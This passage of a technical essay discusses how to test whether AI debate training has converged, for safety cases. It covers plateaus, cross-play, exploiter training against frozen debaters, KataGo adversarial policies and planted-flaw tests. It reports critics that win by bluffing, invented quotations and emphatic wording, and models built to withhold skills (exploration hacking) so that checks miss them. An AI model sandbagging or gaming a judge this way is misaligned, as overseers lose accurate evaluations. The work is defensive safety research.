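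Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, observed this in a very small setting. They trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. In the second stage it reliably headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and in the last stage it went straight to the cheese. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, stayed roughly level within each stage and fell sharply between them. Someone who stopped training on the second plateau would have seen diminishing returns and a mouse that usually did well, but would have missed the final improvement.

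Their theory also predicts how long a plateau might last. It describes an idealised learner that weighs a policy's regret against its complexity, as measured by a number called the local learning coefficient. The learner moves from a simple policy to a better but more complex one after about n\* episodes, where

n\* / ln n\* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

If the complexities differ by 20 and the regrets by 0.01, the move comes after roughly 20,000 episodes. If the regrets differ by only 0.001, it comes after roughly 250,000. So the small improvements, which are the ones that matter for a strict δ, would come last and after the longest plateaus. These numbers are only illustrative because, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge, we don't know how closely ordinary gradient training follows this idealised learner.

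A curve can also look flat because learning is slow, and a low enough learning rate will flatten any curve. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a critic built to defer to the proposer on one topic, and it was still improving at the end of the run, long after an ordinary critic had levelled off. A developer who cites diminishing returns should therefore report the learning rate and, ideally, raise it temporarily to see whether reward changes.

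### Repeat runs

Training with several random seeds helps catch runs that had bad luck. If the runs end at different reward levels, the lower ones have stopped short of what the model can do. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because they usually start from the same model. A critique that the model almost never produces will be missing from every run, and a model disposed to withhold something will withhold it under every seed.

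Debate training provides little evidence even on the easier point. The three baseline runs by Kenton and colleagues differed only in their seeds, but the four debate runs each used a different word limit or prompt. The team reports that the debate runs behaved similarly and varied about as much as the baseline runs. This is mildly reassuring because the result held across different set-ups, but the team didn't repeat any debate configuration to check whether it would produce the same result.

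For a safety case, the developer should compare final behaviour as well as final reward, because critics with the same reward can behave differently. For example, two critics can each win 30% of their debates, one by checking the arithmetic and the other by complaining about the wording of the problem.

### Steady win rates and cross-play

In self-play, where a model trains against a copy of itself, a steady win rate is poor evidence of convergence because it depends only on the difference in strength between the players. If two equal chess players both gain 200 Elo points, they still split their games evenly, even though either would now score about 76% against the other's former self. Two debaters that get worse together also keep a steady win rate. Plotting the critic's reward alongside the proposer's adds almost nothing, since the critic receives whatever reward the proposer doesn't.

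The players may also be cycling through the same strategies. Suppose the proposer can hide a false result in the data or in the code, and the critic has only enough words to check one of them. When the proposer favours the data, training teaches the critic to check the data. The proposer then learns to use the code instead, the critic learns to check the code, and the cycle repeats. The win rate averaged over a long stretch is constant, although neither policy settles.

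Cross-play distinguishes improvement from cycling by pitting checkpoints from different points in training against each other. If a later proposer beats an earlier critic more often than the earlier proposer did, the proposer has improved. If every checkpoint beats the one just before it but loses to much older ones, the players are cycling.

For the debate run with a 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues took checkpoints through training and played each debater against opponents from 5% of training earlier and later. Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics did better against a fixed proposer until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points. Win rates were somewhat stable beyond the 40% mark, where accuracy also levelled off, and the team saw no clear cycles.

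This is better evidence than a flat self-play curve, and a safety case should include it. But it only compares neighbouring checkpoints. There are twelve 5% intervals between the 40% mark and the end of training, so a one-point gain in each would be too small to see in a single comparison but would add up to twelve points. Slow cycles could also go unnoticed. Playing every checkpoint against every other would show whether either had happened, without further training.

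The required precision is harder to achieve, because testers have to detect differences as small as δ. If debates are independent and win rates are near one half, measuring a difference to within one percentage point takes about 20,000 debates per pairing. Measuring it to within one debate in 2,000, the limit worked out earlier for sabotage that the model times deliberately, takes about 8 million. Using the same questions for both opponents would lower these numbers, but probably not by enough to make it practical to test for the stricter limit.

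Every opponent in cross-play also comes from the run under test. If no critic in that run ever opened the file of undisclosed comparisons, cross-play can't show how much reward a critic would have gained by opening it. Testers therefore also need to train new opponents against a frozen debater.

### Winning without finding flaws

All of these checks except the accuracy curve measure how well debaters persuade the judge, so training can converge by these measures on a way of winning that has little to do with flaws in the answer.

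The clearest example is the early runs without a word limit, in which the critic won by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that accuracy collapsed during training. A critic that wins nearly every debate has a flat reward curve and no better strategy available, so by the tests above it has converged. It may be close to an equilibrium of the game as the judge scores it.

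The word limit restored the balance but did not make the critic honest. In the main runs, the critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over ambiguities in the problem, such as whether numbers could be complex. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction, and critics ended up behaving the same way with either prompt. With 150 words to use, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language.

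The problems got worse when the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the question. When the proposer could rebut these claims, the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate than in the two-turn debate, and the proposer was almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The extra turn made no difference with the standard judge. But the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse its opponent in its rebuttals.

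As the proposer improves, the critic has fewer chances to win honestly. A critic that wins only when the answer is wrong can win at most 25% of debates when 75% of answers are right, and at most 5% when 95% are right. Fooling the judge into rejecting correct answers then becomes the critic's main way to win more, so successful training itself creates some of the pressure to do this. On tasks with an answer key, developers can quickly check for this by comparing the critic's win rate with the proposer's error rate. If the critic wins 40% of debates and only 25% of the answers are wrong, the judge rejected a correct answer in at least 15% of debates.

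A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss fits this account. Its set-up was similar, with a weaker AI judge and mathematics problems, but the debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems before training. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues stress that in their own experiment neither solving nor criticising was close to its limit at the start. They also note that the other experiment allowed its debaters only 768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, which they regard as an artificial handicap. Because the two experiments differ in several ways, we can't tell which difference mattered, and the arithmetic above is only one possible explanation.

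In both experiments the proposer got better at mathematics even though the critic was partly bluffing. That may be good enough for training. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, and compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who may lie as long as the proposer ends up correct. The critic has to do more in the safety case, because debate also has to screen the finished research papers. A critic that objects to everything doesn't help the judge tell a sabotaged paper from a sound one. The word limit is also a problem here, as the team recognises, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

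A developer should read a sample of debates from late in training and measure the share of critiques that identify a specific, real flaw. If that share has stopped rising while the critic still wins, the run has converged on a critic that wins by persuasion.

### Three explanations for a flat curve

If the critiques look sensible, the curves are flat and the checkpoints are evenly matched, the debaters may have reached an approximate global equilibrium. They may instead be stuck in a local optimum, where every small change of strategy lowers reward but a large one would raise it. A critic that is good at quibbling could be stuck this way, because its first clumsy attempts to audit data files would lose debates that quibbling would have won. The third possibility is exploration hacking.

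| Result | Global equilibrium | Local optimum | Exploration hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward goes flat | Expected | Expected | Expected in the simplest form |
| Runs with different seeds agree | Expected | Likely if all start from the same model | Likely, for the same reason |
| Later checkpoints do no better | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Reward jumps after a long plateau | Counts against it | Fits well | Possible if the withholding breaks down |

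The last two explanations give different reasons why a good move is rare, but only its frequency affects training. If the critic audits the files in one attempt out of 10,000, a run with 800,000 attempts will contain about 80 audits, and an update can reinforce each one that wins. If the critic audits them in one attempt out of 100 million, the run will most likely contain no audits. The logs would look the same whether the model had never learned the move or was avoiding it.

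Withholding can also produce a rising curve. Jang and colleagues describe models whose reward rises but settles below the best achievable level, although the strongest of the models they built to withhold kept flat curves.

Even the Google DeepMind critic's early plateau is ambiguous, because the model had unused ability but this judge may not have rewarded using more of it.

### Evidence from inside training

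Buhl and colleagues' early ideas for an exploration guarantee include three that would use the training process or the model's internals to decide between these explanations. The researchers expect that new methods of looking inside models will be necessary.

**Predicting the returns to exploration.** The developer estimates how much reward a wider search would find, then checks whether training found it. One way to make the estimate could be best-of-n sampling, which generates n attempts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If a single critique wins with probability 0.05, at least one of 32 independent critiques wins with probability 1 − 0.95³² = 0.81. A trained critic that still wins only 5% of the time has evidently missed reward that a wider search would find. Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so the developer would train a second model to predict the gain from sampling,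 given only the debate.

Sampling from the debater won't reveal a move that it avoids in all 32 attempts, so the proposal is to sample from a different model that the developer trusts. Trusted models will often be weaker, in which case the estimate is only a lower bound on the missing reward. It would expose a strong critic that does worse than the best of a weak model's 32 attempts, but not one that does moderately well and could do much better. Selection by the judge can also make the estimate too high, because the highest-scoring of the 32 critiques may be the most misleading one. The predictor also wouldn't show why reward is missing, though an exploration guarantee doesn't require that.

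UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of its research agenda, lists both the sampling estimate and the predictor as open problems and gives no results for either. Best-of-n sampling has had a related use in debate, as a less demanding substitute for training in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues cite. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. These results seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary finding that a frozen critic didn't help, which is a reason not to assume that sampling predicts the effects of training.

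A **heuristic explanation** is a formal account of why a network behaves as it does, held to a looser standard than a proof. For debate, it would have to explain, for example, why the critic's reward stopped rising at 0.3. The reason might be that no critique the model can represent would win more often, or that a mechanism in the weights suppresses critiques that would. Unlike the other checks, a heuristic explanation would directly show whether training has converged, but it is also the least developed proposal. Buhl and colleagues describe it in one sentence and give no procedure or trial.

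**Perturbation analysis** comes from singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the grid experiment. The theory connects a network's learning to the geometry of its possible weights. Researchers in the field measure susceptibilities, meaning how strongly a model would respond to a slight change in its training data. A developer could estimate how much the critic's reward would change if slightly more of the debates depended on undisclosed comparisons. If it would rise a lot, the critic is probably already close to having the skill those debates require, and it is suspicious that ordinary training never brought it out.

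Such a measurement is local, so it suits exploration hacking better than the other kind of failure. Jang and colleagues' definition of a withheld skill includes skills that a small change to the weights would reveal, and a local measurement might detect these. It could miss a better strategy that is far away in weight space. The developer would also have to choose which data to vary, and might not think of the kind of debate that matters.

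This proposal has the most theory behind it of the three. The sketch cites earlier work that measured susceptibilities in small language models, and Elliott and colleagues have since extended the theory from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. Their experiment found that the complexity measure rises when regret drops, but it did not test whether susceptibilities can reveal withheld skills. In the last stage, the complexity estimate drifted downwards in every run while the policy hardly changed, so movement in these measurements doesn't always mean that behaviour is changing.

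The theory would be hard to apply to debate for other reasons too. Elliott and colleagues could calculate the best achievable reward exactly, and therefore the regret, because their environment had only 14,520 possible states. In a debate, nobody knows the best achievable reward, and the test is meant to find out whether the debaters are near it. Their main theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy's average from the same starting point. This holds when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent the best policy. It fails with a noisy judge. If the best possible critic wins 60% of its debates on a question, its average reward is 0.6, but each win earns 1. Finally, the theorem covers one agent in a fixed environment, whereas each debater faces an opponent that is also learning.

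## Training a new opponent against a frozen debater

Testers can find weaknesses that most convergence checks miss by freezing one player, so that its weights stop changing, and training a new opponent, called an exploiter, only to beat it. For example, two copies of a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors draw every game. Their win rates are steady and later checkpoints do no better than earlier ones, so they would pass most checks for convergence on a finished training run. But an exploiter that always plays paper beats either of them every time. The strongest possible exploiter, as in this case, is called a best response.

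### Measuring exploitability

Let V(P, C) again be the critic's average reward when proposer P meets critic C. If testers freeze the proposer, the most a new critic could gain is max V(P, C′) − V(P, C). If they freeze the critic, the most a new proposer could gain is V(P, C) − min V(P′, C). *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines exploitability as the average of the players' gains, which for two players in a zero-sum game is

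e(P, C) = ½ [max V(P, C′) − min V(P′, C)].

The current reward V(P, C) cancels out. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, two players who always choose rock have an exploitability of ½[1 − (−1)] = 1, the highest possible. Two players who choose at random have an exploitability of 0, which happens only at an equilibrium. If a pair of debaters has an exploitability of at most δ/2, neither can gain more than δ by switching policy, which is the limit the safety case requires.

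An exact best response can be computed only in small games. For larger games, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2020) trained an opponent with search and reinforcement learning and used its score to estimate exploitability. In small games this estimate converged to the true value, and in large ones the opponent learned to exploit AlphaZero, a strong self-play program. The score is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might exist.

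### Exploiters against superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) froze KataGo and trained new networks to beat it. The new networks started from random weights and first played early, weak KataGo checkpoints. They could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but had no access to its weights.

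The first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The team then blocked KataGo from passing when that could change the result, and repeated the training. The second exploiter got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game. Amateurs could beat this exploiter, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo without becoming a strong player. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

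KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original exploiter stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained exploiters beat all three.

| Frozen KataGo | Positions searched per move | Exploiter's compute, as a share of KataGo's | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
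| Strongest network in 2022 | None | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| The same network with the passing ban | 4,096 | 14% | 95.7% |
| December 2023 network, after training on ring positions | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Under 5% | 81% |

In the nine-round defence, KataGo and an exploiter were trained in turn. The final KataGo beat the exploiters from all the earlier rounds, which would look like steady progress in checkpoint cross-play, but it lost to a new exploiter that had never played the intermediate versions. Changing the network's architecture didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a single opponent with the same strength and habits may do little to make a model explore. A debater trained with one model in both roles also faces such an opponent.

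The precedent shows that great strength in self-play can coexist with a large weakness that takes little compute to exploit. We can't infer from it how large debaters' weaknesses are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but an exploiter has more options in debate than in Go, which has a narrow set of legal moves and an exact rule for who won. Debaters can write almost anything, and an exploiter can target the judge as well as its opponent.

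### Setting up the test for debate

When both roles share weights, testers need two copies of the model so that they can update one without changing the other. They also need to run the test twice, freezing a different role each time.

| Frozen debater | New debater | If the new debater gains | If it gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Critic | The old critic was missing reward | Supports the old critic, against this proposer only |
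| Critic | Proposer | The old proposer was missing reward, perhaps from lies | Supports the old proposer, against this critic only |

Training a new proposer against a frozen critic is a search for lies that the critic misses. The critic described earlier almost always misses one of ten ways of faking a result, so a new proposer that discovers this gap can win 95% of debates with false papers. Testers should therefore use questions with known answers and count how many of the new proposer's wins come from false answers.

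Training an exploiter takes the least compute when it starts from the trained debater, but it then inherits that debater's habits. A checkpoint from before debate training has fewer of those habits but has to learn to debate again. Starting from random weights worked for Go but is impractical for a debater, which has to read and write. Tseng and colleagues started some exploiters from an early checkpoint to encourage variety, and one found a new way to make KataGo needlessly give away two stones. Testers should also use several starting points, so that their exploiters find a wider variety of weaknesses.

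**Compute.** In Go, 1% of KataGo's training compute would have been enough to find the passing trick but not the ring trick. For debaters, testers should compare the exploiter's compute with the compute spent on debate training, because the exploiter starts with the original model's general knowledge. A quarter of the debate-training compute would be a larger share than any exploiter in the Go table used, although debate might need more. Testers should plot the exploiter's reward against compute and keep training while the reward rises. If they run out of compute before it stops rising, they should report the gain as "at least" the measured amount.

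The judge keeps the same weights, prompt, number of votes and word limits as in training, because changing any of these could alter the reward by itself. For example, lifting the word limit would let the critic win by writing more, as Kenton and colleagues found. With the judge and one debater fixed, training the exploiter is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which should be easier than training against an opponent that also changes.

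At the end, the old and new debaters each play the frozen opponent on the same held-out questions, and the difference in their average rewards is the estimated gain.

### Telling a real flaw from a trick on the judge

Suppose a frozen proposer answers 1,000 mathematics problems and gets 750 right. The old critic wins 300 debates, 180 of them against wrong answers. The new critic wins 450, 200 of them against wrong answers. Its reward has risen by 15 percentage points, but only 2 of those points come from exposing more errors, and the other 13 come from persuading the judge to reject correct answers.

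Either kind of gain shows that the old critic was not at equilibrium in the game as the judge scores it, but the two kinds need different repairs. If the new critic finds more real flaws, the developer should improve the critic's training. If it fools the judge more often, a more competitive critic would make the verdicts worse, so the developer has to repair the judge or the rules first and then repeat the test. Wang and colleagues did something similar with the passing ban. They checked that it hadn't noticeably weakened KataGo, and their second exploiter then found a deeper weakness.

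Without an answer key, testers can rewrite each winning critique in neutral language, keeping only its factual claims. If the judge then changes its verdict, the original wording was probably much of the reason the critique won. A person with more time than the judge can also check the claims, for example by opening the data file to see if the undisclosed comparisons exist. Testers should also include some answers they already know to be sound, since a critic that often wins against those is bluffing.

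On tasks with an answer key, testers could instead reward the critic only when it persuades the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained their slow-learning critic this way against a frozen proposer, but the proposer was the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, without their debate training. The critic also had to defend the proposer when the proposer was right. The run therefore provides little evidence about how much a new critic could gain against their trained proposer.

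### Which debater a stable reward clears

Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for an exploration guarantee, one of which is to train the critic further while holding the proposer's policy constant. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall significantly, they would take that as evidence that the proposer was not exploration hacking.

The result is better evidence about the critic than about the proposer. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors, and the proposer always plays rock while the critic always plays paper. The critic already wins every game, so further training can't help it, and the proposer's score stays at −1. The proposer passes the test despite playing as badly as possible. A debate proposer that deliberately lost every argument about one topic would pass for the same reason. To expose it, testers would have to freeze the critic and see whether a new proposer earns more.

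The test does reveal something about the proposer if a lenient critic was inflating its reward. If a stronger critic can't lower that reward, the reward is an estimate of what the proposer can earn against any feasible critic. Testers then need to determine whether that reward is high enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a threshold for the proposer's expected reward in prover-estimator debate. If the critic plays well, a proposer that can't break its arguments into well-supported subclaims that it can answer has an expected reward below this threshold. The reward must therefore stay above the threshold after extra critic training, not just stay stable, to be evidence that the proposer can do this. The measurement would have to be very precise because the rewards at stake can be tiny, as in the earlier example with three levels of recursion.

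Their theorem also complicates the reverse test, because in a Stackelberg equilibrium the critic only has to respond well to the proposer it faces. If that proposer chooses at random among rock, paper and scissors, always playing rock is as good a response as any. A new proposer that always plays paper will beat this critic every time. That result would rule out the safety case's stronger condition, that neither player can gain by switching strategies, but it wouldn't rule out a Stackelberg equilibrium.

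### Exploiter tests with language models

The simplest recent test uses matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two options. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) fitted an opponent to the choices of six models, using half of each model's replies to select the opponent's move and the other half to score it. The split also matters for debate, because an opponent scored on the questions it was trained on would look stronger than it is.

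The opponent gained between 16% and 56% over its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomizer, the highest gain was 14%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 with a randomizer, the fitted opponent did 1.5% worse than equilibrium play, but the confidence bounds allow a gain of up to 14.3% for an opponent that knows the model's exact choice probabilities. So an opponent's failure to exploit a model doesn't rule out a sizeable weakness, even in a game with two moves. The author chose these analyses after reading the replies, so they are exploratory.

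*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters for Liar's Poker, a bidding and bluffing game. Each played from a fixed seat against a frozen checkpoint of Solly, an agent trained by self-play. Against a checkpoint trained for only 10,000 steps, the exploiters won about 1.0 per round. Training one exploiter per seat is a useful precedent for debate because a model might be strong as proposer and weak as critic.

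In debate, best-of-n sampling is a rough substitute for training an exploiter. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) generated 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. Picking the critique that most lowers a solution's score imitates a critic that has trained against that solution. The earlier finding that optimising the critic added little comes from this experiment, which used 28 coding, puzzle and formal-proof questions.

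That result concerns accuracy, whereas exploitability depends on how much reward the critic gains. Testers could calculate this gain from the same samples, as the drop in the proposer's win rate when the critic chooses from more critiques. The full experiment, with 20 rebuttals to each critique, took 52,500 calls per question and cost about $500, but leaving out the rebuttals would cut the number of calls to about a twentieth.

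A small gain would mean little, because sampling, unlike training, can't develop a strategy across many questions. Arcadia Alignment also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so a critic would often raise and withdraw several supposed flaws before settling on a real one. By then, the judge was likely to distrust the critic.

### When the exploiter holds back too

If an exploiter gains reward, anyone with the two models can replay the debates and confirm the gain. If it gains nothing, there may be no better strategy, or the exploiter may have failed to find one. In the nine-round Go experiment, three exploiters did relatively poorly against the version of KataGo they trained on. The final exploiter beat all three versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier exploiters had got stuck. A tester who had run only one of those three could have mistaken its poor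 performance for evidence that KataGo was robust.

More training runs can reduce the risk of missing a weakness by bad luck, but they don't help if the exploiter avoids the same moves as the model it was made from. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that the critic is near its best, a 40% chance that ordinary training fell short and a 20% chance that the model is withholding. An exploiter made from the same model has a one-in-three chance of missing an ordinary shortfall on each run, independently of the other runs, and always misses withheld strategies. After three runs with no gain, the probability of an ordinary shortfall falls to about 2%, while the probability that the critic is near its best rises to 65% and the probability of withholding rises to 33%.

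Missing every time is the extreme case, but the models that Jang and colleagues built show that this kind of resistance is possible. Brown and colleagues' test is closer to an exploiter run. They built a critic to defer on one topic, health, and trained it against a frozen proposer that lied on half of a set of multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions that the underlying model could answer correctly when asked directly.

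At the start, the critic caught 8% of the lies about health. With a perfect judge, it caught about 74% after 6,380 training steps, compared with around 90% for an ordinary critic. It had caught about 58% only four passes through the data earlier, so a tester who stopped then would have badly underestimated what it could do. These estimates are noisy because they come from about 54 questions.

Recovery was slower with weaker judges. When the judge penalised only one in ten deferrals to a health lie, agreeing with the lie earned 0.9 on average and exposing it earned 1, so the small difference in reward gave training only a weak signal. Exploiters from the same model may therefore be least reliable when the judge is weak, which is the situation debate is meant for. The critic in this experiment also had only a fixed habit and had not been trained to resist, and the researchers chose a learning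 algorithm that could learn even when every attempt failed.

Testers can reduce the problem by building exploiters from different models. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025) proposes training a diverse group of AIs on the best attempts any of them makes. A strategy then stays hidden only if every AI in the group avoids it. Testers could similarly train exploiters starting from older models or from other developers' models.

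An outside critic may win because it is more capable than the model under test, and the safety case's equilibrium claim could then still hold. Testers can check by fine-tuning the original model on some of the winning critiques and then giving it new questions. If it finds similar flaws on those questions, the model was capable of the strategy and debate training had failed to find it.

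## Planting known flaws and counting what the critic catches

An exploiter run can show that a better critic exists, but it doesn't measure how often the current critic exposes a false answer. The developer needs that catch rate to work out whether a debater would get more reward by lying than by answering honestly. Nobody has a list of the false answers in open-ended research, so testers plant flaws in answers they have verified as correct and count how many the critic exposes.

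### Running and scoring the test

1. Testers collect correct answers of the kind the system will produce in deployment. For a research paper they also need the data and code, because the critic will be able to open those files.
2. They copy each answer and plant one flaw in the copy, recording what they changed, the type of flaw and how hard it should be to find. If they change a number in a table, they also change it wherever the text repeats it, unless the inconsistency is the flaw.
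3. Someone who didn't plant the flaw confirms that it makes the answer wrong and that the critic could find it in the material available.
4. Testers run debates on the flawed and clean copies, with the judge, prompts and word limits they will use in deployment. The critic never sees both versions of an answer.
5. They score whether the critic noticed the flaw, whether it stated the flaw correctly, whether it persuaded the judge, and how often it raised a false alarm on a clean answer.

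If the proposer has a second turn, it has to defend the flawed answer as its own. A proposer that admits the error when challenged would make the critic look better than it is.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) sorts planted errors into three levels of difficulty. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might give an equation impossible units. The levels are comparable only within one type of error, so a subtle citation error may be harder to find than a subtle mathematical one.

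Suppose testers run 300 debates on flawed answers and 300 on clean ones.

| What testers count | Example result |
|---|---|
| Critic points to the flawed passage | 255 of 300 flawed answers (85%) |
| Critic correctly says what is wrong with it | 225 of 300 flawed answers (75%) |
| Judge rules against the flawed answer | 210 of 300 flawed answers (70%) |
| Critic alleges a serious flaw in a clean answer | 90 of 300 clean answers (30%) |
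| Judge rules against the clean answer | 30 of 300 clean answers (10%) |

Reward depends on the judge, so the catch rate d is 0.7. Clean answers win 90% of the time, so h is 0.9, and the margin, which is how much reward the proposer loses by lying, is 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6. A developer who used the 85% figure would overstate the margin as 0.75. The other scores help locate the problem. If the critic often finds the right passage but can't explain the error, the developer should work on the critic. If the critic explains the error but still loses, the problem may be the judge or the word limit.

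Testing critics on correct work as well as flawed work can reverse their ranking. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve models the specification for a hardware module and either a correct or a buggy version of its code. GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, accepting 1.8% of the buggy versions to Haiku's 3.5%, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct versions, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. If a judge followed these verdicts, the margin between its acceptance rates for correct and buggy code would be 0.39 with GPT-4.1 and 0.95 with Haiku.

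Mahmud also checked whether the models had flagged buggy code for the right reason. Across all twelve models, 94% of correct detections also identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41% of them, which means many of its detections were lucky guesses.

Mistakes in the answer key can matter as much as mistakes by the critic. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" modules worked correctly but had failed their tests because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to miss. If 3% of planted flaws aren't really flaws, a perfect critic will appear to miss 9 out of 300, and testers can never show that it misses fewer than 1%.

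Checking that each flaw is detectable makes the test fair but limits what it covers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a 2026 audit of AI reviewers, confirmed that each of 145 planted errors was detectable and set the answer key in advance. A deceptive proposer would try to remove the evidence that reveals the flaw. Testers should therefore judge detectability from everything the critic can open, not from the paper alone, and report results separately for flaws whose evidence is hard to reach.

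### How OpenAI tested its critic

The best-known test of this kind is in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The team trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The team also let the contractors query a critic and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though the team didn't strictly enforce it.

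The contractors then compared several critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique pointed out the recorded bug, missed any other severe problem, or included a nitpick or an invented problem. They agreed with each other more about the recorded bug than about the other questions. This is a large part of why researchers plant flaws, since people who can't reliably judge a free-form critique can still check whether it mentions a particular error.

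CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could probably have beaten the models. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

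The models also reported nonexistent problems far more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, and contractors working with CriticGPT did so less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people working alone. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims, so a developer can raise the catch rate just by letting the critic write more.

In this experiment, the inserted bugs were harder to find than the natural ones. But a previous rater had already caught every natural bug, since they came from answers marked down for a clear error. Natural errors that nobody had noticed could be much harder to find. The team found signs of such errors in training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem in one of these answers, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the rating. Without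 critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Testers who need error-free answers as controls should therefore not rely on one person's approval.

Training on planted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Relative to ChatGPT, it did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. A developer who trains a critic on planted flaws therefore needs to test it on flaws from planters and methods not used in training.

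McAleese and colleagues had less success with hard competition problems. They sampled ChatGPT many times to get pairs of passing and failing solutions, then asked contractors to pick the passing one with the help of critiques. The critiques made no significant difference, because the critics couldn't spot the bugs. The team suspects an imbalance in computing power was the cause, since ChatGPT had made many attempts to find the solutions and the critic had only one. Critics have improved since 2024, but a proposer in training also makes many attempts and learns which ones get past the critic.

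### Recent results on papers, code and proofs

The code in the CriticGPT tests was mostly short. Newer benchmarks plant errors in whole research papers, which are closer to the output in the deployment Buhl and colleagues describe.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models insert errors that undermine a central claim of a machine-learning paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting text. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) looked for one error in each of 115 papers.

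| Benchmark | Best system tested | Errors it found |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5, allowed ten guesses per paper | 39% |
| *ProReviewer* | A specially trained model with 8 billion parameters | 27% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical, a system that combines several models | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |

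The benchmarks differ too much for these figures to measure progress from 2025 to 2026. Xi and colleagues discarded any error that a fresh copy of the model that planted it could find, which lowers the scores by design. *ProReviewer* also counted an error as found only if the final review listed it as a weakness, and some of the errors counted as missed appeared in the system's own log.

Human reviewers are a weak baseline. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

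The prompt can matter as much as the model. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 29% of the errors when Zubeldia and colleagues gave it a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61% when they gave it detailed instructions. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to clean papers were clearly wrong. But when the stronger systems objected to the mathematics, 30% of their objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A judge who can't check the mathematics would struggle to tell which of these objections to believe.

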